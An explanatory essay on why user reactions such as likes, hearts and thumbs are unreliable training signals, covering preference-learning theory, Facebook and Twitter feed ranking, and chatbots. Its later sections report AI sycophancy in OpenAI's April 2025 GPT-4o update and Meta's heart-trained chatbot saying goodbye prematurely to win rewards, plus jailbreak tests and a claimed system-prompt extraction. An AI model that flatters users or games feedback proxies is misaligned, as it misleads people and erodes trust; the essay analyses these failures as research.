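Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical chatbot that helps school students apply to American colleges. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. A chatbot trained on their choices would mention the grants less often. That would save most users a little time, but some poorer students might never learn how they could afford college.

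Averaging satisfaction scores assumes that one person's score means the same as another's. If the majority's difference of 0.1 mattered as much to them as the minority's full point did to them, A would be the better answer. Comparisons can't show how much each difference mattered, because they record only which answer each person chose.

Even if satisfaction can be measured on the same scale for everyone, people's choices between two answers may not reveal which one satisfies them more on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this with two imaginary populations in which answer A is worth 0 to everyone. In one, B is worth 3 to half of the people and −1 to the rest, an average of 1. In the other, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, an average of −1. Both populations split evenly between A and B, so any method that uses only their choices must rank the answers the same way for both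 and be wrong about at least one.

Ranking by Borda count has some advantages over ranking by average satisfaction. Halpern and colleagues note that it favours widely acceptable answers over polarising ones, and Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. However, Borda count has its own weakness, because people can gain by misreporting their preferences.

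Widely acceptable answers may also be bland. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equal groups of users who ask for summaries. One strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average value of 1.33 and medium ones 1, but Borda count ranks medium first, even though medium summaries win only about 50.3% of comparisons with either alternative. Training that pushes hard towards the highest score could still make medium summaries the norm.

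They also found that the two rankings disagreed in real survey data from 5,101 people's answers to a Pew Research Center question about buying an electric vehicle. But they chose the question as an illustration, and had to estimate how strongly people felt from how common each answer was, so the result is poor evidence of how often such disagreements occur.

The example with 100 users assumed that people always choose the answer they prefer. If the 60 users with a slight preference chose A only three-quarters of the time, A would win 45% of comparisons and the model would correctly rank B higher. People tend to be less consistent when they care less, so inconsistent choices can help.

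*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses this idea to calculate how far below the best achievable average user satisfaction could be after training, in the worst case. It defines a method's distortion as the best achievable average divided by the average the method achieves, so a distortion of 2 means users get half the average satisfaction they could have had. Satisfaction runs from 0 to 1, and β measures how consistently people choose what they prefer. When β is 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time.

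If each user provides only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

for some population. At a β of 5 this is about 2.5, so users could end up with only 40% of the achievable average. For large β, the minimum is roughly β/2, while the worst case for standard reward modelling is at least about β. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a chatbot to win comparisons directly instead of first giving each answer a score, achieves the minimum. These figures describe the least favourable population that Gölz and colleagues could construct mathematically, and real losses may be much smaller.

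### Predicting a spread of scores

Since comparisons can't always reveal the average, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed detecting where a single score conceals disagreement. Their method, distributional preference learning, trains a model to predict a spread of scores for each answer. In one version, the spread is a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation d, and the predicted probability that people choose a over b is

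Φ((m(a) − m(b)) / √(d(a)² + d(b)²)),

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, people should choose the better answer 92% of the time. If both are 2, the figure falls to 64%. During training, the model can therefore widen the spread of an answer that wins less consistently than its average would suggest. Another version divides the probability among ten fixed scores.

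The researchers tested the method on a public dataset from Anthropic in which people compared chatbot answers. In half of the comparisons, people picked the more helpful answer, and in the other half, the less harmful one. When the researchers combined the halves, the criterion became hidden context.

At first, the models inferred the criterion from the prompt, because most of the harmful requests were in one half of the dataset. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons using the opposite criterion.

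They then gave the models pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, and counted how often each model preferred the harmful answer. They also measured how often the models agreed with people about which answer to an ordinary request was more helpful.

| Model | Labels used | Harmful answer preferred | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
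| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, average score | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, cautious score | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from a cautious score, which the researchers took from the bottom 1% of each answer's predicted spread of scores. This score penalises answers that are good by one criterion and bad by another, such as detailed instructions for a crime. Predicting a spread did not help by itself, because when judged by their average scores, the new models preferred harmful answers more often than the single-score model trained on the same data did.

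Caution worked well here because disagreement was a sign of harm. With the three kinds of summary, caution would again favour the medium length, the only length the groups agree on.

The spreads did help detect the mixture of criteria. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated what share of the variation in scores came from differences between answers, and attributed the rest to hidden context. For the bell-curve model, the share was 89% on the helpfulness labels, 77% on the harmlessness labels and 53% on both together. But the researchers had built this hidden context into the data themselves, and it consisted of two criteria rather than many users with different habits.

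Later work tested the idea on disagreements between annotators. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that ordinary reward models gave similar scores whether people agreed or disagreed about the answers, while models that predicted a spread of scores could identify the divisive answers. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) found that ratings often form clusters or opposite camps instead of scattering around an average. A bell curve fits such ratings badly, because its peak may fall at a score that hardly anyone gave. The paper's model can predict several peaks, and did so more often when annotators disagreed more.

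### What an even split can mean

A wide spread still doesn't explain why people disagree. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, consider a question on which choices divide equally between two answers. There are three simple explanations:

- **Noise.** Each person's choice varies at random from one occasion to the next.
- **A lasting split.** Half of the people always prefer one answer, and half always prefer the other.
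- **No preference.** People don't favour either answer, but the interface makes them pick one.

When users' choices disagree, a developer might average them if the disagreement is noise, personalise the answers if it is a lasting split between users, and ask a better question if people have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues proved that anonymous, forced choices cannot distinguish between these explanations, however many choices are collected. Meta's heart data were anonymous in this sense.

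Asking the same person twice helps show whether an even split reflects lasting differences between people. Two different people would disagree half of the time under all three explanations, but one person would contradict themselves half of the time if there were no lasting split, and never if the split were entirely lasting. Repeating the question can't distinguish noise from the absence of a preference, so the interface also needs an option to choose neither answer.

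The proof assumes that a person's two responses are independent, apart from the effect of the person's lasting preference. Someone who remembers their first choice and repeats it to seem consistent would make the split look more lasting than it is. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on artificial data that met their assumptions.

### Do differences average out with enough data?

With millions of users, one might expect individual habits to average out. Sometimes they do. If every item satisfied the same share of generous and sparing users, the overall like rate would be

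15.25% + 17.25% × share satisfied.

The rate of likes always rises with satisfaction, so a model trained on everyone's likes together would rank the items correctly but misjudge how much evidence any one person's like provides.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a similar result for comparisons. Suppose hidden context adds random variation to each answer's value, independently and with the same distribution for every answer. Standard training will then rank answers by their average value, under a mild condition on the distribution. Because the variation is equally likely to help either of two answers, the one with the higher average does at least as well against every rival and beats the other more often than it loses to it. It therefore has the higher Borda count.

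Accidental taps and passing moods probably come close to meeting this condition. When variation does meet it, more data makes the ranking more reliable. But the argument fails if the variation depends on the item, as it does when people with different habits have different tastes. With a billion more users like those in the first example, item Y would still get 24.7% and item X 21.8%.

Reading every copy the same way also fails when copying habits depend on the task. Suppose satisfied users copy 40% of factual answers but 2% of conversational ones, and nobody copies an answer they dislike. Then 20% of readers copy a factual answer that satisfies 50% of them, while 1.8% copy a conversational answer that satisfies 90%.

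Wang and colleagues measured this kind of error by simulating copying in three datasets of rated chatbot answers, treating the ratings as the true preferences. A reward model that counted every uncopied answer as bad explained 12%, 15% and 55% of the variation in the ratings. Their own method, which also estimates how likely each answer is to prompt an action, explained 31%, 52% and 79%. Its advantage was largest when satisfied users rarely copied anything, just as satisfied users of real chatbots rarely click hearts or thumbs. But nobody in the simulation copied an answer they disliked, so the results don't show how either method handles people who use an action to express doubt.

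Averaging can fail when people have opposite habits, even if those habits have nothing to do with taste or task. If 60% of people press a heart as praise and 40% press it to mark doubts, at the rates used earlier, an item that satisfies everyone gets hearts from 32% of viewers and an item that satisfies no one gets them from 28%. The difference is small, but enough data would reveal it. If the two groups are the same size, both items get hearts at the same rate. If most people use the heart to mark doubts, more data makes the model more confident in the wrong ranking.

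Whether averaging works for a real service therefore depends on how its users' habits relate to their tastes and tasks. Fairly good evidence links habits to tasks, as with Meta's AI characters, but the evidence about tastes is much weaker. None of the studies described so far measured whether the same items satisfy frequent and infrequent likers equally, so it is unclear how often a less satisfying item wins as Y did.

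## What went wrong when feeds were ranked by these actions?

Facebook's feed is the best-documented case of a company ranking posts with one set of weights for everyone. Most of the evidence comes from more than 1,300 internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen shared and that members of Congress and journalists obtained in 2021. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself* (Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues) lists the ones that the news site Gizmodo has since published.

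### Facebook's points for likes, comments and anger

In late 2017, people were commenting on, liking and resharing Facebook posts less than before, as Metz reported in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. Facebook responded with a measure called meaningful social interactions, which gave points to different actions, and ranked the feed to maximise those points. It publicly presented the change as a way to bring friends and family closer.

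Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that Facebook's feed ranking gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment, message or reshare. Facebook then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

The emoji reactions were love, haha, wow, sad and angry, which Facebook had added to the like button in 2016. Merrill and Oremus (2021) found in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* that from 2017 the ranking formula counted each of them as five likes. Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji took an extra step, so it probably reflected a stronger feeling. But people can feel strongly about a post without being satisfied with it, and an employee warned that the weights might favour controversial posts. Facebook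 later changed the weights several times.

| Period | Like | Love | Angry |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| From 2018 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, before September | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

An angry reaction can have opposite meanings. One person who reads that a landlord has evicted a family may be angry with the landlord and want more such reporting, while another may be angry because they think the story is false. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, once suggested in a public reply that a user could press the angry face to express dislike. Anyone who did so while the reaction had a positive weight in the ranking would have seen more of what they disliked.

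Comments caused the same problem. In 2018 the publisher BuzzFeed posted a list called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which received 16,000 comments, many criticising BuzzFeed for writing it. If Facebook counted all the comments as significant, they earned as many points as 480,000 likes. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained to Facebook that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed relied on Facebook for readers, so it had its own reasons to object to the new formula.

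Some weights had little to do with what an action meant. Merrill and Oremus report that Facebook gave high weights to new features it wanted people to adopt. The weight on live video went as high as 600.

### What the documents establish

The documents are good evidence of the weights and of what employees knew about them. In 2019, Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news about politics and health. In July 2020, the company's researchers reported that viewers were less likely to consider a civic post trustworthy, important or good for their community if it had more haha reactions. Haha was still the most common reaction to civic posts, and the ranking formula gave each one more weight than a like.

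In tests in August 2018, Facebook's new ranking slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. In repeated company surveys that summer, however, many users said their feeds had got worse. The surveys don't prove that the new weights were the cause, but Facebook could not have seen the problem from its engagement figures alone.

Later changes to the formula provide better evidence about cause and effect. Facebook had been boosting posts it expected to draw comments or shares further down a chain of reshares. In early tests, weakening this boost for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook adopted the change in spring 2020.

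After Facebook set the weight of the angry reaction to zero that September, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were no less active. But Facebook made other changes at the same time, such as no longer counting single-character comments, so the change in weight may not account for the whole improvement.

The weights' effect on politics is less clear. In an internal report from April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that a Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. This is one team's estimate of its own behaviour, although a party has little to gain from admitting that it has become nastier. Hagey and Horwitz also mention a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages in the 15 months after clashes over Catalan independence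 in autumn 2017, but the conflict itself could explain much of that.

Some critics thought the reporting overemphasised anger. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* stressed that Facebook had given all five new reactions the same weight. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that people used the love reaction 25 to 30 times as often as the angry one, so love had far more influence overall.

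According to a document from 2020, users pressed angry 429 million times a week, love 11 billion times and like 63 billion times. Even at five points per reaction, angry would have supplied less than 2% of the points from these three buttons. But angry reactions were concentrated on certain posts, where they could make a large difference. At the original weights of one point per like and five per reaction, a post with 20 likes and 30 angry reactions would have earned 170 points, while a post with 100 likes and no reactions would have earned 100.

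Facebook spokesperson Andy Stone told Hagey and Horwitz that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that a team was working to limit this. Another spokesperson, Dani Lever, told Merrill and Oremus that the company tries to reduce the distribution of posts that create negative experiences, including those with a disproportionate number of angry reactions. None of the three disputed the weights, and Lever confirmed that the angry reaction still had a weight of zero in October 2021.

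A weight of zero stops the formula from counting a complaint as approval, but it also discards the reactions of readers who were angry with the landlord and wanted to know more. One Facebook employee noted that posts that make people angry might be essential to protest movements against corrupt regimes, and another suggested studying who reacts angrily and why. But the company gave each emoji the same weight for every user. Maghakian and colleagues later used Facebook reactions in a simulation to test whether a system could learn what the reactions mean to different users.

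### Plays and subscriptions

A feed can also serve people badly when it learns only from positive actions, because what people do may differ from what they aspire to. *Choice of Implicit Signal Matters* (2022) tested this by deploying two recommenders in a live podcast recommendation service with millions of users. One was trained to increase plays and the other to increase subscriptions. What people listened to differed substantially between the two.

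The study found that people engage with different types of podcast in different ways. A recommender trained on plays can therefore favour some types over others and undermine what the study calls users' aspirational interests.

Suppose someone subscribes to five comedy podcasts and five history podcasts, but plays nine comedy episodes for every history episode. A recommender trained on plays would offer her mostly comedy. She would have fewer chances to find a history podcast she liked enough to play, and her record would seem to confirm that she wanted comedy.

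The researchers' remedy was calibration, which adjusts a list of recommendations so that its mix of categories matches a target. For this listener, the target might be half comedy and half history, or something between that and her actual listening. They found that more balanced recommendations could help satisfy a person's different interests. But somebody still has to choose the target, and a subscription isn't always a better guide to her interests than a play. She may have subscribed to the history podcasts as a New Year's resolution and since lost interest.

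### What Twitter's ranking selected

Plays and subscriptions are behaviour, so neither directly measures whether people are glad they saw a recommendation. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked 806 Twitter users about individual tweets. At the time, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting actions such as retweeting, replying, watching a video or staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

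Over two weeks in February 2023, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each participant. The researchers then collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. They mixed the two sets and asked participants about each tweet, including what emotions it expressed and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

The table compares the ranked tweets with the recent ones. Differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers varied among the recent tweets. A difference of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

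| Measure | Ranked tweets compared with recent ones |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of those opponents after the tweet | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

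Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked timeline than with the chronological one. But participants wanted the ranked timeline's tweets only very slightly more than the latest ones from accounts they followed, and they wanted its political tweets less.

One possible explanation is that the ranking treated furious replies as signs of interest. But participants weren't asked why they had replied to or lingered on anything, so the audit can't distinguish misread actions from other causes. For instance, people may read angry tweets with real interest and later wish they hadn't.

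Milli and colleagues also simulated a timeline based on what people said they wanted, using the ten tweets that each participant had rated highest out of roughly 20. This timeline was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side than Twitter's timeline did, and about as much towards the other side. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, the timeline became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side. A platform would have many more tweets to choose from, so its results could differ.

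The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and the audit captured each timeline at a single moment. A concurrent audit by Bouchaud and colleagues also found that Twitter's ranking selected more emotional tweets. On lasting effects, Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which switching off the usual ranking for up to three months did not measurably change how hostile people felt towards their political opponents.

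Twitter's formula has also changed since the audit. It used predictions of ten kinds of engagement in April 2023 and fifteen in May 2026. The audit is therefore good evidence of what the ranking selected in early 2023, but not of what X selects today.

### Users who steer the feed

Many people know that a system is learning from what they do and act accordingly, but Facebook, the podcast service and Twitter all assumed that people's actions were reactions to the content. In the interviews by Li and colleagues, 19 of 34 users said they sometimes ran a search to change what the platform recommended. Twelve had taken a break from a platform or switched to another because their recommendations had become repetitive or irrelevant, in one case to "let the recommendation system cool down".

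Some people also took other users into account. One woman swiped past posts instead of pressing "Not interested" because she thought that if many people pressed it, a post might not reach those who needed it. Li and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people held back likes or ignored posts they liked.

Feeds didn't always match what users wanted. One participant searched for exam centres and then received posts about good-luck rituals, which made her anxious. Another had searched many times for a volleyball anime and couldn't get rid of posts about it after she had moved on to a different series. People who believe that one search or one finished video can fill their feed with similar posts for weeks have a good reason to avoid searching or finishing the video, even when they are interested.

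Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player to measure how much people change their behaviour, which interviews can't show. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* analyses how 657 people used it in two five-minute sessions. Only the instructions differed. The player chose songs at random, so nothing participants did affected what they heard during the sessions.

The researchers told half of the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the general population's taste in music. Before the second session, they told one group that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to listening time. A third group was told neither.

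People who thought likes and dislikes mattered most rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who thought listening time did. Expecting personal recommendations also led people to give 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skip three more songs within the first five seconds, and spend less time on each song. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to teach the algorithm more.

Participants might have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted, which could explain why people gave more likes after hearing that likes mattered. This is a less convincing explanation of why the listening-time group, whose instructions didn't mention likes, gave fewer likes than the group with no information. It also doesn't easily explain the effect of promising recommendations, because each participant saw only one version of the study's purpose.

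But the experiment counted likes and dislikes together and did not check them against what people enjoyed. Someone who rates twice as many songs may be giving twice as much honest feedback. The evidence that some of the feedback was misleading comes from a survey afterwards. One participant had given a thumbs-up to a song by the punk band Blink-182 to get more punk, explaining, "I hated that Blink 182 song, but I love Blink". Another sometimes withheld a thumbs-up from a song they liked so that similar artists wouldn't fill their feed. A third clicked "like" on things they didn't enjoy and "dislike" on things they did, to stop YouTube from pigeonholing them.

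Cen and colleagues used ChatGPT to classify the survey answers. It classified about 47% of participants as definitely adapting their behaviour on the services they normally used, 28% as not doing so and the rest as unclear. These proportions varied considerably when ChatGPT repeated the task, so they are rough estimates.

Younger and older participants also differed in how they tried to influence their recommendations. The promise of recommendations led participants under 35 to make 5.6 more fast skips, and older participants to make 1.3 more. Older participants seemed to rely more on likes and dislikes, but that difference was too uncertain to establish. Younger listeners may therefore be more likely to use a fast skip to influence what is recommended to them.

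### A like as a request

Cen and colleagues explain this behaviour with a simple model. A naive user chooses whichever action is most rewarding now. A strategic user chooses the actions that lead to the greatest total enjoyment over a longer period:

total = enjoyment now + enjoyment of each later recommendation.

Pressing like has almost no effect on how much a user enjoys the current song. A strategic user therefore presses like if they expect it to improve later recommendations, whether or not they enjoyed the song.

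Suppose a listener rates the songs she usually gets at 6 out of 10. She enjoys a cheesy pop song but thinks a feed full of cheesy pop would soon become tiresome. Then she hears a bad song by a punk band she loves.

| Song | Enjoyment now | Expected enjoyment of later songs if she likes it | If she doesn't | Her action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheesy pop | 8 | 5 | 6 | No like |
| Bad punk song | 2 | 7 | 6 | Like |

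A system that took her likes as a measure of enjoyment would rate the punk song higher than the other one. This would work well if the system used her likes only to decide what to play her next, since she wants more punk. It becomes a problem when the service also uses her like to estimate how good the song is and recommends it to other people.

Her actions also depend on how she thinks the system works. If she learns that it uses only listening time, she may stop pressing like and skip the pop song halfway through instead. Both probabilities in her feedback habit would change, although her taste had not. A company might therefore have to measure its users' habits again after changing its formula, or even after a news story about the formula.

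This also makes A/B tests harder to interpret. If a new version of a feed receives more likes, users may be enjoying it more, or, as Cen and colleagues point out, they may be enjoying its recommendations less and pressing the button more often to get different ones.

### When other people can't see a like

People like posts for reasons besides steering their feeds, and some of those reasons depend on who can see the like. In June 2024, X stopped showing users what other people had liked, although a post's author can still see who liked it. A like still steers the feed as well as it did before, and users can still acknowledge a friend's post with one, but they can no longer use it to tell their followers anything.

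Making likes private could encourage people to like posts they would be embarrassed to like in public. If so, the earlier records understated interest in such posts, and the new ones would be better evidence of it. In the survey by Cen and colleagues, several people described using private browsing to look at things without affecting their recommendations, and one mentioned avoiding embarrassing searches outside it. Private likes would not help them much, because the recommender still receives every like.

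A rise or fall in total likes would be weak evidence about any of this, since it could also come from a redesign or a busy month of news. Better evidence would come from comparing posts that are risky to like with ordinary posts by the same people, before and after the change, and from asking users about their reasons.

### Why exaggeration pays

When a service combines many people's feedback into one score, users can also gain by exaggerating. Suppose Ana and Ben share a playlist, and the app plays whichever of two songs has the higher average rating out of ten.

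| | Song X | Song Y | App plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's honest ratings | 6 | 5 | |
| Ben's honest ratings | 4 | 6 | |
| Average if both are honest | 5 | 5.5 | Y |
| Average if Ana reports 10 and 0 | 7 | 3 | X |
| Average if Ben also reports 0 and 10 | 5 | 5 | Either |

By exaggerating, Ana gets the song she slightly prefers, but Ben loses more than she gains. If Ben exaggerates too, the songs tie, and the ratings no longer show that he cared more about the choice than she did. A system with a record of Ana's habits could give her 10 less weight, but a pooled model treats it like anyone else's. Borda count, which standard reward models follow in theory, has the same weakness.

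Even without a rating scale, users can exaggerate how much they like a post by choosing an action with a higher weight than a like. Some Facebook users commented with a single full stop to help a post appear higher in the feed. Until September 2020, each of these comments counted as 15 likes.

With millions of users, one person's exaggeration barely affects a shared score, so most individuals have little reason to exaggerate. People who want to shape their own recommendations have much more reason, as do organised groups, whose members can all exaggerate in the same direction.

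Cen and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Haupt and colleagues in which users exaggerate how they differ from other people, which particularly affects minorities. For example, someone who enjoys both chart hits and Portuguese folk music might skip the hits at first so that the service doesn't classify them as a typical pop listener. The service would then recommend folk music to them, but it would also wrongly learn that people who like folk music dislike the hits.

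## What went wrong when chatbots were trained on users' reactions?

A feed only selects and orders posts that people have already written. A chatbot trained on reactions learns to write answers that attract more of them, so a mistake about what a reaction means can change what the answers say. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have each published evidence about this from their own products.

A heart or thumbs-up can mislead a company because people use it differently. Even if everyone used it the same way, it could still mislead, because people sometimes approve of an answer that isn't good for them. Learning how each user gives feedback would help with the first problem but not the second.

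### Meta's experiment with hearts

Han and colleagues compared several reactions before choosing the heart to train the Meta AI chatbot. A rise in a new user's heart share was associated with 8% higher odds of continued use, compared with 5% for the same rise in thumbs-up share. The team also considered a heart easy to interpret as positive. But when they read through the data, they found hearts on several kinds of message, including encouraging ones, factual answers that seemed correct, and messages that ended a conversation warmly.

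They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every version. During training, the chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the one that scored best. In the A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | Weight of 0 | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
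|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts received | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so a 28% increase means about 1,280 per million responses instead of 1,000. The 95% confidence interval for the increase is about 19% to 37% for the strongest version and about 1% to 19% for the middle one. These calculations treat every prompt as independent, so the real uncertainty is greater if a few users give many of the hearts.

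The helpfulness scores, which came from a second reward model trained on paid annotators' comparisons, fell by 4% and 16%. The answers had moved away from what annotators preferred, but the percentages don't show how much worse they were, because such scores have no natural zero. Han and colleagues think some loss is unavoidable, because training harder for hearts leaves less room to improve anything else.

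The team also read samples of the answers. Both versions trained on hearts were more cheerful, used more exclamation marks and asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as before. Their answers stayed about the same length.

### How a goodbye became a habit

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. The chatbot's habit probably developed in four steps:

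1. A user finishes a good conversation and says goodbye.
2. The chatbot says goodbye too, and the user presses the heart on that last message.
3. The reward model learns that a goodbye makes a heart more likely.
4. In training, answers with a goodbye score higher, so the chatbot says goodbye more often, even when the conversation has barely started.

A goodbye was a sign that a conversation had gone well, but it didn't make the conversation go well. In one sample, a user greeted the chatbot, and it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. In another, a user typed gibberish several times, and the strongest version answered each message with a new farewell.

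These goodbyes were the easiest symptom to spot, but they can't explain most of the extra hearts. In the strongest version, the share of responses containing "bye" rose by about 2 percentage points. If those responses still received hearts at twice the average rate, they would account for only about 2 points of the 28% increase. Much of the rest probably came from the warmer tone, since the largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

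The missing follow-up questions may have a similar explanation. People who are asked a question usually answer it rather than press a heart. In one example, the reward model gave a higher score to a reply that listed sources of support for an unhappy user than to one that asked what was on the user's mind. Meta's character team later found the same bias against questions in thumbs-up data.

All of this could happen even if every user reacted in the same way. Modeling each user's habits separately would have led to the same mistake unless the model also accounted for when in the conversation each reaction came.

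Differences between users may have contributed more to the change in tone. Hearts were concentrated in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so people who used the chatbot for these purposes supplied many of the positive examples. The resulting cheerfulness also reached people who asked about other things. Han and colleagues report results by type of use, not by user, so we can't tell how much of the change came from a minority who give many hearts.

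As a remedy, they suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer also has a high helpfulness score. A goodbye would then be acceptable at the end of a conversation but not in reply to a greeting. In the experiment, they limited the problem by giving predicted hearts less weight.

### What a correlation of 0.95 shows

Han and colleagues also checked whether their reward model could predict how users would react to a new version of the chatbot. They took ten versions that had not been trained directly on hearts and used the reward model to score each one's answers to the same 10,000 prompts. They compared these scores with the change in hearts when real users tried each version. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match.

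They concluded that hearts are a solid proxy for satisfaction, but the correlation can't support this because both sides of the comparison measure hearts. Suppose people pressed the heart only to say goodbye, and a new version of the chatbot cut conversations short and so said goodbye twice as often. A good reward model would correctly predict twice as many hearts, even though users would be less satisfied.

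The A/B test comes close to this example. The reward model scored the strongest version 33% higher on average than the one with no weight on hearts, and users gave it 28% more hearts, so the prediction was fairly accurate. But that version was less helpful by annotators' standards and sometimes dismissed people who had just arrived. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, so a high score did not guarantee accuracy.

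Hearts are linked to continued use, but this may be because people who already like a chatbot both press more hearts and return more often. Training a chatbot to win more hearts wouldn't necessarily make anyone return. The results for the three versions don't include how many users came back.

Han and colleagues acknowledge that they are not optimising satisfaction itself. They recommend using the score in release decisions only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

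### OpenAI's April 2025 update

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. By Sunday it was clear that the new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI, it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

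OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. According to the second, the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down, along with changes to how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI believed these changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

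A made-up example shows how changes that look harmless separately can cause trouble together. Suppose a user shares a bad business plan, and the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one. The candid answer scores 80 on the primary reward and 50 on predicted thumbs, while the flattering one scores 60 and 90. One proposed change gives predicted thumbs 30% of the total weight, and another unintentionally raises the flattering answer's primary score by 5 points.

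| Changes made | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80 | 60 | Candid |
| Thumbs only | 71 | 69 | Candid |
| Other change only | 80 | 65 | Candid |
| Both | 71 | 72.5 | Flattering |

A developer who tested each change separately would approve both. OpenAI also reported that each of its changes had looked beneficial by itself. But its posts don't give the weights or the effect of each change, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much the thumbs ratings contributed. OpenAI thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift, because user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

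The model's instructions may also have played a part. Fortune (2025) reported that the hacker Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted them from the model, including a line about matching the user's "vibe". If the line was genuine, it could have encouraged agreement even without any training on thumbs. OpenAI's first fix was to change the instructions, but this doesn't show that they caused the flattery, because changing them would have been a quick way to reduce it whatever the cause.

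Signs of trouble also appeared before the update. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) describes emails that OpenAI's leaders received in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The reward added in April can't have caused those conversations, although earlier training on feedback might have. OpenAI's first post lists thumbs among the signals it uses to teach its models, without mentioning that they were new.

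A critic's forum post, *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, oversimplifies the evidence by tracing GPT-4o's sycophancy to training on the thumbs buttons alone.

### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI tested the update on a small group of users before releasing it. It measured their thumbs ratings, which of two answers they preferred and how much they used the chatbot, and the results suggested that they liked the new version. But if training on approval has made a model too agreeable, a test that measures approval is likely to favour that model. Meta's correlation had the same weakness.

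Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. Their job was to judge whether the answers were good, not only whether they enjoyed them, so their impressions were a different kind of evidence from users' reactions. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts. It later called this the wrong decision, added sycophancy tests, and promised to block future releases over such concerns even when the A/B results look good.

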